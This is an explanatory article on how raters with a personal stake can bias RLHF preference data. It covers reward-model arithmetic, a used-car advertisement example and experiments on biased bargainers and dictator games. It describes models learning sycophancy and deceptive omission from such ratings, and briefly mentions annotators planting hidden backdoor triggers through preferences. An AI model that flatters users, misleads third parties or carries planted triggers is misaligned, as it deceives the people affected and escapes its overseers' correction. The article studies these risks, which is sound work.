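# Self-interested bias in human feedback: when raters gain from the AI behavior they judge

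## How human ratings shape AI systems, and what it means for a rater to have a stake

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to predict text. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then use many thousands of these choices to train the model to give the kind of answer people picked. The method relies on people finding it fairly easy to say which of two answers is better, even though writing a good answer is hard and writing a formula for one is harder still.

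A rater is anyone whose judgment of an AI system's behavior is used to train or supervise it, such as a paid annotator, a user, an expert, or an outside evaluator. Some raters have a stake, meaning that they gain or lose depending on how the AI behaves. If that stake biases their ratings, a model trained on those ratings can learn the bias.

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, and the data typically arrives over about six weeks. Companies also gather judgments from their own users through thumbs-up buttons and side-by-side comparisons. Outsiders can seldom check who the raters were. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no developers of an open model had released both its full human preference data and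 an account of how they collected it.

### From a comparison to a trained model

RLHF has three steps, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay them out: collect human feedback, fit a reward model to it, and optimize the AI system against the reward model. The feedback usually takes the form of preference data, records of which of two or more outputs a person judged better. The reward model is a second model, often a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. It takes a request and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible, and the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

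P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these predictions, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each answer's score plus a random disturbance, independent from one answer to the next, and picks the answer with the larger sum. The formula therefore accounts for chance but not for a rater's interests. If every rater silently adds a bonus to answers that benefit them personally, the fitted score of those answers includes the bonus.

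In the last step developers adjust the AI system so that its answers score highly, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty exists because the reward model is only an approximation, and a system that chases its scores without restraint tends to find degenerate text that scores well. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each answer. With a penalty coefficient λ, the best possible trained model has a simple form:

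odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((rA − rB) / λ)

For example, a user selling a used car might ask an assistant to write the advertisement. Answer A leaves out a gearbox fault and answer B mentions it, so A helps the user at the buyer's expense. In this example, disinterested raters, who are unaffected by which answer wins, choose A 40% of the time, while raters who expect to sell cars with the assistant's help choose it 60% of the time. Both percentages are invented. The reward gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.405, with disinterested raters and +0.405 with the sellers. The table shows the result for different mixtures of the two kinds of rater, assuming that the starting model was equally likely to write either advertisement and that λ is 0.1.

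| Raters with a stake | Ratings that favor A | Reward gap (rA − rB) | Odds of A to B after training | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.405 | 1 : 58 | 2% |
| A quarter | 45% | −0.201 | 1 : 7.4 | 12% |
| Half | 50% | 0 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Three quarters | 55% | +0.201 | 7.4 : 1 | 88% |
| All | 60% | +0.405 | 58 : 1 | 98% |

A 20-point difference among raters becomes a near-total reversal in the model because, from equal starting odds, the trained odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/λ. At λ = 1, the model would write A as often as raters chose it. At λ = 0.1, raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1.

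A coefficient of 0.1 is not extreme, though its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on reward models, reports trying 0.01 and 0.05 in reinforcement learning and getting the best results at 0.01. The example is less realistic in assuming that training reaches the ideal optimum. Real runs only approximate it, and the reward model has to fit many thousands of comparisons at once. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had written A once in a thousand tries, the sellers' ratings would have raised that to only about 5%.

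Experiments support the direction of the effect, though not its size. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with its user. They took questions in which users state a mistaken belief, and used public reward models to score answers that endorsed the mistake and answers that corrected it. Then they had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer endorsed the mistake more often where average scores favored agreement, and less often where they favored correction. They prove that when optimization is weak, the direction of drift depends on which kind of answer scores higher on average, but under strong optimization a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the average.

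Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. This method starts from the same objective and the same Bradley–Terry formula, so a rater's stake still affects the model.

### Why more raters do not cancel a shared interest

Hiring more raters, the usual defense against unreliable ratings, reduces random error but not a bias the raters share. If disinterested raters choose A 40% of the time, a sample of 100 independent ratings will typically miss that figure by about five percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. But 10,000 ratings from car sellers, who choose A 60% of the time, will typically land within about half a point of 60%, which is still about 20 points from the disinterested raters' figure.

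Careless raters who label at random weaken the measured preference but, given enough ratings, cannot reverse it, whereas raters with a stake can. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses a model in which an annotator either attends to a comparison or labels it at random. If three labels in ten are random, the disinterested raters' 40% becomes 43%, and the reward gap shrinks from −0.405 to −0.28, so B still scores higher.

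*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the general case. It presents a hypothesis about distress among annotators, with illustrative numbers, but the same arithmetic applies to self-interest. If a fraction f of ratings comes from people whose probability of choosing A has moved by δ, the pooled probability moves by f × δ, however many ratings there are. In one of the paper's examples, a fifth of the ratings move by 15 percentage points, so the pooled probability moves by three points, from 50% to 53%. With λ at 0.1, that shift takes the trained model from choosing A half the time to choosing it about 77% of the time.

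Shared circumstances also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Raters who work for the same vendor under the same rules tend to make the same errors, so each additional rater adds less information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured that correlation among RLHF annotators. It would make estimates of the shift less precise but would not change the size of the shift itself.

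*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports a similar result from a simulation in which researchers corrupted the ratings used to train a system that predicts human scores. With random noise in 30% of the data, the system's predictions still accounted for more than half of the variation in the scores. Systematic distortions did more harm. The simulation included raters who consistently mark high or low and raters who use only a narrow range of scores, but it did not include raters who all want the same outcome.

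Checking whether raters agree with one another, a common form of quality control, helps little here because raters with the same interest will agree. If equal numbers of car buyers and sellers rated the advertisements, and each group favored its own side equally, their biases would roughly cancel and the combined figure would be close to that of disinterested raters. Feedback from users rarely has that balance, because the thumbs-up button is shown to the seller but not to the buyer.

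### Bias, misreporting and legitimate preference

A seller who picks the advertisement that omits the gearbox fault may honestly think it is the better answer, reasoning that buyers can arrange their own inspection and that everyone leaves such faults out. This is self-serving bias, a sincere judgment of what is fair, true or good that leans toward the judge's own interest.

Another seller may disapprove of the omission but still pick the response that makes it, because enough such picks will produce an assistant that sells cars. This is strategic misreporting, which means giving a rating that differs from one's real judgment in order to steer the trained system. Casper and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which an annotator plants a hidden trigger in the model by preferring harmful behavior whenever a certain phrase appears.

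Now suppose the two advertisements differ only in tone, and the seller prefers the breezier one. This preference is legitimate, because a personal assistant should serve its user's interests, and the seller can judge the tone better than a panel of disinterested strangers would. Favoring one's own interests becomes bias when the rater is supposed to speak for other people or apply a standard, such as honesty toward buyers.

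Whether a rater's preference counts as bias depends on what the developer does with the ratings. A seller's taste in prose belongs in a model tuned to that seller, but if a company pools it into a model for everyone, it also shapes what the model writes for people with other tastes. Rawat (2026) argues in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on who did the rating and how the developer combined the results, rather than a neutral "human preference". "Biased" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone decides whose preferences the ratings should capture. Liu and colleagues treat that choice as an open problem for statisticians, who could aim at an average across people, the preferences of a subgroup, or each person's own.

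These cases call for different responses, but preference data do not distinguish them, because each is recorded only as A over B. The seller's taste for breezy prose should not be corrected at all. For misreporting, economists have designed strategyproof rules for combining ratings, under which nobody gains by reporting dishonestly, though Rawat notes that such rules somewhat reduce the quality of the final model. These rules would discourage the seller who knowingly misreports but would not affect the one who sincerely sees no harm in the omission, since that seller is already reporting honestly.

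Disinterested raters can also be wrong. A rater with no car to sell may know nothing about gearboxes, and the 40% in the example is a benchmark for measuring the effect of a stake, so it shouldn't be taken as the correct answer. People with a stake often know more and pay closer attention.

### The kinds of stake

The most obvious stake is financial. A shopkeeper who rates an AI shopping assistant's recommendations earns more if the assistant learns to recommend the shop's goods. Raters can also gain from favorable treatment that involves no payment. For example, a job applicant who rates the software that screens applications has reason to prefer a version that lets their own application through.

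Validation is harder to see as a stake, because the rater gains only the feeling of being right. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister may give a thumbs-up to the answer that blames the sister. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model, released in April 2025, that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing it within days. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift, though it blamed the combination of several changes. It still considered the signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

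One precaution would be to have answers rated by someone other than the person who wrote the request. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would reduce sycophancy, because raters tend to favor answers that match their own beliefs, including mistaken ones. Lambert lists the idea as an open question and notes that it is hard to carry out in a long conversation, because the person typing has to choose an answer before the exchange can continue.

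Users and paid annotators both have a stake in saving effort. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. For its coding agent, Cursor turns user interactions into reward signals and can produce a new version every five hours. A programmer in a hurry may accept code that saves ten minutes today and leaves a flaw for a colleague to find. Casper and colleagues observe that annotators paid by the example have an incentive to cut corners. Clicking at random does limited damage, but if annotators all take the same shortcut, such as preferring whichever answer looks more confident, their ratings will share the same error.

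An employer's goodwill can matter to raters as much as pay. An annotator hoping for another contract may choose the answer the client seems to want, and an outside evaluator may go easy on the AI company that commissioned the evaluation. Selecting raters who already agree with the developer can have a similar effect, even when nobody feels pressure. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI has described choosing human evaluators for their agreement with its researchers' judgments. Replacing the raters with an AI model does not remove the problem, because the labels reflect the developer's written principles or the labeling model's own training, and the developer has interests too.

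Five of the ten cases below draw on experiments in which participants have money or favorable treatment at stake. One covers bargainers and hired experts, three cover different kinds of game in which people train an algorithm or choose its training data, and one covers ratings of algorithms that make decisions about the rater. Two more cases, on chatbot feedback and preference datasets, come closest to how developers train models in practice. The last three bear mainly on what might reduce this bias, and they cover the theory of strategic raters, the record of paid auditors, and studies of people who choose rules before knowing their own position.

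## Bargainers and hired experts who judge in their own favor

Lawyers tend to predict court outcomes that favor their own clients. Spamann (2024) notes in a review of the research that lawyers also choose which side to work for, so this tendency alone does not show that having a client biases them. A clean test has to assign the sides and show everyone the same evidence. Researchers have run such tests on students bargaining over a lawsuit and on psychologists who believed that one side in a court case had hired them. None of these experiments involved AI, but they isolate the effect of having a stake, which ordinary preference data do not.

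### One accident, one case file

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer based their experiments on a real accident in Texas. A car had hit a motorcycle from behind, and the motorcyclist was suing the driver for $100,000. The researchers gave students 27 pages of testimony and witness reports and randomly assigned each student to play the plaintiff or the defendant. They wanted the file to support arguments on both sides. Nobody had seen the collision, the driver admitted drinking earlier in the day, the motorcyclist might have entered the intersection carelessly, and the claim for pain and suffering looked high given the medical evidence.

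Each plaintiff faced one defendant, and both knew that the other had read the same pages. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the stakes in the 1995 version. The defendant began with $10 in real money, and $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth $1. Every five minutes, the two sides submitted secret offers. If the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side owed $5,000 in legal fees. A pair that never settled had to accept the award of a judge who had read the same file. The judge awarded $30,560, or $3.06 in real money. By then each side owed $2.50 in fees, so the plaintiff kept 56 cents.

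Before bargaining, each student predicted how much the judge had awarded and said what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. A prediction within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019), which later reused the file, reports that the "judge" was really an expert in civil litigation who had put a value on the case. That matters little here, because the researchers were studying the gap between the two sides rather than who was right.

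The first experiment, published in 1993, involved 160 students. Plaintiffs predicted an average award of $38,953, and defendants predicted $24,426. The gap of $14,527 was nearly half the actual award. The gap on the fairness question was wider, at $17,709. Students also remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other, and pairs whose predictions were further apart settled more slowly and less often.

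Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reran the case in *Creating Convergence* with 98 business students, whose course grades depended on how well they bargained. Among the 26 pairs that bargained under the ordinary rules, the two sides' predictions differed by $21,783 on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. Across the whole experiment, predictions were $6,562 apart in pairs that settled and $41,800 apart in pairs that did not.

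### Learning one's role after reading the file

Another possible explanation for these figures is that stubborn or optimistic people both make extreme predictions and bargain badly. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) addressed this by varying when people learned their role. One group learned their roles before reading the file and making their predictions. The other group learned theirs afterward, just before bargaining.

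Babcock and colleagues later wrote that people who learned their role late showed no self-serving bias in their predictions and settled more effectively. The lack of bias was almost guaranteed, since nobody can favor a side before having one. Their success at bargaining is more informative, because by the time the talks began, both groups had the same roles, the same money at stake and the same possible fees, yet people who had read the file without a role found it easier to agree. Autor adds that once the analysis accounts for how differently the two sides saw the case, the timing of the role no longer seems to matter. The explanation in Autor's notes is that reading evidence in a biased way is easier than revising an unbiased estimate one has already made.

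Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again fewer pairs settled when people knew their roles before reading, and the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, so small that a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit a real effect and no effect, mostly favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success. A cautious reader would accept the direction of the 1995 result, with some doubt, but not its size.

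### Experts who believed one side had hired them

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) studied professionals rather than students playing litigants for a few dollars. Their subjects were 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who advise courts on how dangerous an offender is. The researchers recruited them by offering free training, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, and paid them to review case files. Some of the experts believed they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defense, but they all scored the same four offenders from old cases. The deception was necessary because lawyers in real trials seek out experts who are likely to support them, so a difference between the experts could come from the lawyers' choices.

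Each expert scored the offenders on two standard instruments: the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which rates personality traits and past conduct, and the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of another sexual offense. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they worked for the defense. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Other differences were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues claim an effect only for some experts.

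The researchers paid for the review regardless of the score. The experts' stake was therefore at most a sense of being on a side, or perhaps a hope of further work. An AI evaluator might similarly want to keep an employer's goodwill.

### Sincere bias or deliberate advocacy

People can favor themselves without being dishonest when a question has more than one defensible answer. Babcock and colleagues describe an older experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. Equal pay would give the second worker $25, and the same hourly rate would give $35.71. On average, participants who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair, while those who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker chose $30.29, about halfway between the two standards.

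A reader of a 27-page file has many more choices of this kind. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. Spamann connects it to coherence-based reasoning, in which people who begin to lean toward a conclusion reinterpret the remaining evidence to fit it. More information can therefore increase the bias. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that, in simulated labor negotiations, background information about the dispute made the two sides' views of a fair outcome more self-serving.

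The rival explanation is that people knowingly overstate their side's case. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* points out that an attorney may exaggerate the chance of winning to extract concessions, while the client still needs an objective estimate. If participants were doing the same, they would be misreporting strategically, and their private beliefs might be accurate.

The bargaining experiments are evidence against this, at least as a complete explanation. A student's prediction had no effect on the judge's award, so deliberately inflating it could only forfeit the bonus. The bonus was a dollar, which is a weak incentive, but larger sums may not help either. *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) studied students playing prosecutor or defense counsel in a simulated criminal case, and Stark and Milyavsky report that even an offer of 100 euros for accurately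 predicting the ruling did not reduce the bias. Students in the tort case also acted on their predictions even when it lost them money. A plaintiff who privately valued the case at around $30,000 had good reason to settle before the fees consumed most of that amount. And people who learned their role late had just as much reason to bluff, yet they settled more often.

Some of the gap may still come from students playing a role. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that students may have exaggerated because they thought litigants behave that way, but argue that real rewards make this less likely. Studies also do not always find self-serving beliefs. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a close variant of a well-known 2015 experiment on such beliefs with a larger sample and did not reproduce the original findings. If anything, beliefs leaned in the opposite direction.

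It is harder to tell whether the forensic experts were biased on purpose, because they were not rewarded for accuracy and so lost nothing by shading a score. Murrie thinks most people in the field sincerely try to be objective, according to Medical Xpress' *Bias in the courtroom* (2013). After the study, the researchers sent participants their scores so they could compare them, and Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still did not recognize the bias in themselves. This is consistent with unnoticed bias, but an expert who had shaded a score on purpose would also be unlikely to admit it.

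### Warnings and written weaknesses

When the tort-case researchers told bargainers about the bias, neither its size nor the settlement rate changed. Babcock and colleagues say the warned bargainers expected the bias in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune.

Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case worked much better. In the 1997 experiment, 23 pairs did this after reading the file and before making their predictions. The gap between their predictions was $4,676, compared with $21,783 in the other pairs, and only 4% failed to settle, compared with 35%. Their legal costs were about half as high. The instruction, as Stark and Milyavsky reproduce it, also told students that plaintiffs' figures typically ran $20,000 above defendants', so students could have just adjusted their numbers. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because warnings on their own had failed.

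Stark and Milyavsky gave the file to 468 students at 12 law schools, who played the lawyers instead of the litigants. They raised every dollar figure by half, offered gift cards of up to $100 for the best predictions, and toned down the instruction about weaknesses. They also changed the fairness question to ask students for their own view of a fair settlement, "irrespective of the judge's award". The table shows each gap between plaintiffs and defendants as a share of the judge's award, so that the experiments can be compared.

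| Experiment | Gap in predicted award | Same, after listing weaknesses | Gap in fair settlement | Same, after listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, students as litigants | 48% | not tested | 58% | not tested |
| Babcock and colleagues, business students as litigants | 71% | 15% | not reported | not reported |
| Stark and Milyavsky, law students as lawyers | 18% | −7% | 36% | 34% |

The law students' predictions were only slightly biased, and listing weaknesses removed that bias. (The −7% means that defendants' lawyers predicted a slightly higher award than plaintiffs' lawyers, a difference chance could easily explain.) Their views of a fair settlement were twice as far apart, and listing weaknesses barely narrowed that gap. The fairness gap was roughly half a standard deviation, about the same as in 1993. Students who strongly preferred clear answers to ambiguity showed more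 bias than others.

Practicing lawyers may be harder to help. In *Insightful or wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked lawyers with real cases approaching trial to name the minimum result they would count as a win and state their confidence of achieving it. Of the 481 lawyers, 44% got less than that minimum, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says*. The researchers could not reproduce the benefit of considering weaknesses, and suggested that people with more invested in a real case may resist prompts to do so.

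### From a case file to a pair of AI outputs

Comparing two AI outputs is usually more like judging what is fair than predicting what a judge will award, because "better" has several defensible meanings and no later ruling corrects the rater. The law students' judgments of fairness stayed biased even after they listed the weaknesses in their own case. Telling annotators to be objective is unlikely to help more than warning litigants did, and long, complicated outputs may leave more room for bias than short ones.

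Developers might reduce this bias by asking raters to predict which answer a disinterested panel would choose, and paying them for correct predictions. Law students who predicted a judge's award showed half as much bias as when they gave their own view of fairness. Mentioning a neutral party is probably not enough on its own, since the students in the 1993 study had to judge fairness from a neutral viewpoint and still ended up $17,709 apart.

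The lawsuit differs from ordinary rating in many ways that could make raters less biased than litigants. The students spent about half an hour preparing one side of an argument against an opponent, and they were paid according to the result of their own bargaining. An annotator has no opponent, may spend only a few minutes on a comparison, and makes a choice that is one of many thousands. The forensic experts are more like the outside evaluators an AI company hires, whom the section on auditors discusses.

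The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI training, where the relevant comparison is between interested and disinterested raters, because these experiments mostly compare two opposed sides. For a rough estimate, suppose that both sides contribute equally to a gap of half a standard deviation, so that a stake shifts each side by a quarter of a standard deviation. Suppose also that raters' leanings between the two used-car advertisements in the previous section follow a bell curve. A stake of that strength would then raise the share of raters who choose the advertisement that hides the gearbox fault from 40% to about 50%. Under that example's assumptions, with λ at 0.1, the trained model would hide the fault half the time instead of 2% of the time. Nobody has tested whether a stake in an AI system's behavior moves people as much as a role in a lawsuit does.

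Withholding people's roles until they have judged, a practical version of the veil of ignorance, suits paid annotators better than users. A vendor could hide which answer would benefit annotators until they finish rating. Babcock and colleagues recognized that this remedy was limited in their own case, because the parties to a real accident know from the start who was driving. A user who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister also knows from the start which side they are on.

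## The dictator game experiments: training an algorithm that pays its trainer

In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. The game measures how much people will give up for a stranger. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used this game to train an algorithm. The algorithm learned from each dictator's choices and then made its own choice, which paid the dictator and the other player real money. No machine learned from the judgments of the litigants in the previous section, but these dictators, like some AI raters, had a stake in how the system they trained would behave.

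### Thirty choices and a prediction

The researchers recruited 322 students at Goethe University Frankfurt in the summer of 2020 and ran the sessions online. Every student first completed five tedious search tasks to earn 1,200 points, worth €12. Because everyone did the same work, neither member of a pair had a better claim to the money. A random draw then made one member of each pair the dictator and the other the receiver, which gave 161 dictators.

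Each dictator made 30 choices between two ways of splitting points. Option X never gave the dictator less than option Y, so the researchers call X the selfish option. In one choice, X gave the dictator 640 points and the receiver 410, while Y gave the dictator 560 and the receiver 790. Choosing Y cost the dictator €0.80 and gave the receiver an extra €3.80. At the end, one of the 30 choices, selected at random, determined both players' pay.

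The algorithm was a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees. A decision tree learns simple rules from examples, such as "choose X unless the receiver would lose more than 300 points". Ten trees learned from a dictator's 30 choices and voted on which option that dictator would pick in a new, 31st pair. Both players were also paid according to the winning option, and this single decision was worth as much as the dictator's own 30 combined. If the options were 760 points for the dictator and 490 for the receiver, or 440 for the dictator and 710 for the receiver, a dictator who had trained the algorithm to be selfish would earn €3.20 more than one who had trained it to be generous.

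Dictators knew all this before they began, and they had to answer questions about the rules correctly to continue. They could steer the algorithm fairly well. When the researchers trained it on 24 of a dictator's choices and tested it on the other six, it was right about 82% of the time.

The instructions asked dictators to choose the option they preferred, so a selfish choice was an honest preference rather than self-serving bias or strategic misreporting. In some versions of the experiment, though, the algorithm also applied that preference to other pairs.

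### Five versions of the game

In the Baseline version, the algorithm decided only for the pair whose dictator had trained it. In the Externality version, it also decided for a pair of students who would play on a later day. For that extra decision, half of its training data came from the current dictator's choices and half from the future dictator's. The current dictator earned nothing from the extra decision.

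In the Offspring version, the current dictator also received half of what the algorithm gave the future dictator, and the current receiver half of what it gave the future receiver. Offspring Switch added a 50% chance that these two extra payments would be swapped, so that the dictator would get half of the future receiver's points. The Switch version had no future pair, but there was a 50% chance that the current dictator and receiver would swap their payoffs from the algorithm's 31st decision.

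| Version | Dictators | Selfish choices, all 30 | Selfish choices where interests conflict | Weight on receiver when behind | Weight on receiver when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Externality | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Offspring | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% | −0.04 | 0.34 |
| Offspring Switch | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Switch | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% | 0.12 | 0.49 |

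The share for all 30 choices overstates selfishness, because in six of them X was better for both players. The players' interests conflicted in 18 choices, where X paid the dictator more and Y paid the receiver more.

The last two columns come from a model in which a dictator values each split as follows:

value = (1 − w) × dictator's points + w × receiver's points

A weight w of 0 means the dictator cares only about their own points, and 0.5 means both players' points count equally. A negative weight means the dictator would give up points to leave the receiver worse off. The researchers estimated one weight for splits that give the dictator fewer points than the receiver and another for splits that give the dictator more.

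In the choice described earlier, the dictator gets more than the recipient under X (640 to 410) and less under Y (560 to 790). With the weights from the Offspring version, X has a value of about 561 and Y about 551, so an average dictator slightly prefers the selfish option. With the Offspring Switch weights, X drops to 524 and Y rises to 617, so the same dictator clearly prefers the generous option.

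### A second payoff changed little

Dictators who could profit a second time from selfish training were not significantly more selfish. The best comparison is between the Externality and Offspring versions, since in both the algorithm also decided for a future pair. Where interests conflicted, selfish choices rose from 68.3% in Externality to 73.0% in Offspring, a gap that chance alone would often produce (p = 0.39).

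This is weak evidence that stakes do not matter. The researchers chose groups of about 30 to detect a difference of roughly seven percentage points, but individual dictators varied widely. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a 6-point fall to a 15-point rise. That range includes the previous section's rough estimate that a stake moved raters by about ten points.

The design also gave dictators little reason to change their choices. The extra payment raised the stakes for the dictator and the receiver in the same proportion, so a dictator who gave the receiver's points a fixed weight would make the same choices with or without it. Dictators in all five versions already earned money from the algorithm's 31st decision, so the experiment compares trainers who have a stake with trainers who have a slightly larger one. It does not test how a rater with a stake differs from a rater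 without one, which is the question for AI training.

All five versions included an algorithm, so they cannot show whether people choose differently because a machine is learning from them. The ultimatum game experiments in the next section make that comparison.

Telling dictators that the algorithm would also decide for strangers had no detectable effect either. When interests conflicted, dictators chose selfishly 66.0% of the time in the Baseline version and 68.3% in the Externality version. A vendor's reminder to annotators that their labels will affect the public would probably have little effect on its own.

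### A chance of swapped positions reduced selfishness

The possible swap had a much larger effect. Where interests conflicted, dictators chose selfishly 73.0% of the time in the Offspring version and 48.4% in Offspring Switch. Both weights on the receiver's points also rose, and the weight for dictators who were behind rose more.

Comparing several groups on several measures makes it more likely that some difference will appear significant by chance, so Klockmann and colleagues reran their tests with corrections for this. All four differences between Offspring and Offspring Switch, in the two shares and the two weights, remained significant at the 5% level.

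The evidence for other differences was weaker. Dictators in Offspring Switch were also less selfish than those in Switch, but only two of those differences remained significant after correction, and only at the 10% level under the more lenient method: the share of selfish choices where interests conflicted and the weight for dictators who were behind. The gap between Switch and Baseline, 63.9% against 70.3%, was not significant even before correction.

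### Separating generosity from self-protection

A swap gives even a selfish dictator a reason to be generous, since the dictator might get the receiver's points. To separate this motive from a real change in attitude, the researchers worked out what someone who cared only about money would do. They assumed this person would treat each choice as if the algorithm were going to repeat it.

In the Switch version, a choice pays once directly and once through the algorithm, where the dictator is equally likely to get either player's points:

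expected pay = dictator's points + ½ × (dictator's points + receiver's points)

In the example choice, X gives 640 + 525 = 1,165 and Y gives 560 + 675 = 1,235, so a purely selfish dictator should choose Y, the "generous" option.

In Offspring Switch, only the smaller extra payment might be swapped:

expected pay = 2 × dictator's points + ¼ × (dictator's points + receiver's points)

Now X gives 1,542.5 and Y gives 1,457.5, so the selfish dictator should go back to X. Over all 30 choices, a dictator who cared only about money would choose X 70% of the time in Switch and 80% of the time in Offspring Switch.

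The swap should make a purely selfish dictator act as if the receiver's points had a weight of 0.25 in Switch and 0.10 in Offspring Switch. From Baseline to Switch, the weights rose by less than 0.25, so money could explain the whole change. From Offspring to Offspring Switch, they rose by 0.29 when the dictator was behind and by 0.16 when the dictator was ahead. Both increases exceed 0.10, which is the researchers' main evidence that money was not the only cause. They also point out that dictators in Offspring Switch were less selfish than those in Switch, although they had less to gain from generosity.

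The argument is stronger for dictators who were behind. Based on the standard errors, their rise is between about 0.14 and 0.44, which excludes the benchmark of 0.10. For dictators who were ahead, the range is about 0.04 to 0.28, which includes it. But the benchmark is probably too high. It assumes the dictator had no concern for the receiver to begin with, and it ignores that the current dictator supplied only half of the training data for the future pair.

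Comparing Offspring Switch with Switch would be the cleanest way to rule out money as the explanation, because the financial reason for generosity and the observed behavior moved in opposite directions. But the differences between the two were mostly not significant after correction for multiple tests. The swap clearly reduced selfishness, but it is less certain that it did so for reasons other than money.

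The researchers favor an explanation based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people would choose fair rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position they would hold. On this view, uncertainty about their future position led dictators to give less weight to their immediate interests. The researchers also consider that pessimistic dictators may have overestimated their chance of losing from the swap, but they could not check this because they did not ask dictators about it. A rule about trading places may also simply make people look at the other player's points. Dictators took about 14 seconds per choice in Offspring Switch and 10 in Offspring, which fits all three explanations.

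A developer could use this idea without knowing which explanation is right. For example, the developer could tell raters of the used-car advertisements beforehand that a coin flip will decide whether the finished assistant sells a car for them or sells one to them. The chance of a swap changed the dictators' choices even though it affected only a small part of their pay. But only 31 dictators played that version, and raters would have to believe that the swap could happen. Later studies, which the section on the veil of ignorance covers, test the idea more directly by having people choose rules for an AI in a harvesting game.

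### One trainer among many

In the Baseline version, the dictator supplied all the data behind the algorithm's decision. Real training data come from many people, so each rater has little pivotality, or influence over the outcome. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*, tested how dictators make the same 30 choices when other people's data dilute their influence. The figures below come from their 2022 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, and may differ from those in the published article.

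| Version | Dictators | Dictator's share of the training data | Pairs the algorithm pays | Selfish choices, all 30 | Selfish choices where interests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 34 | 100% | The dictator's own | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Shared Pivotality | 34 | 50% | The dictator's own and an earlier pair | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| No Pivotality | 29 | 1% | The dictator's own | 79.2% | 80.3% |
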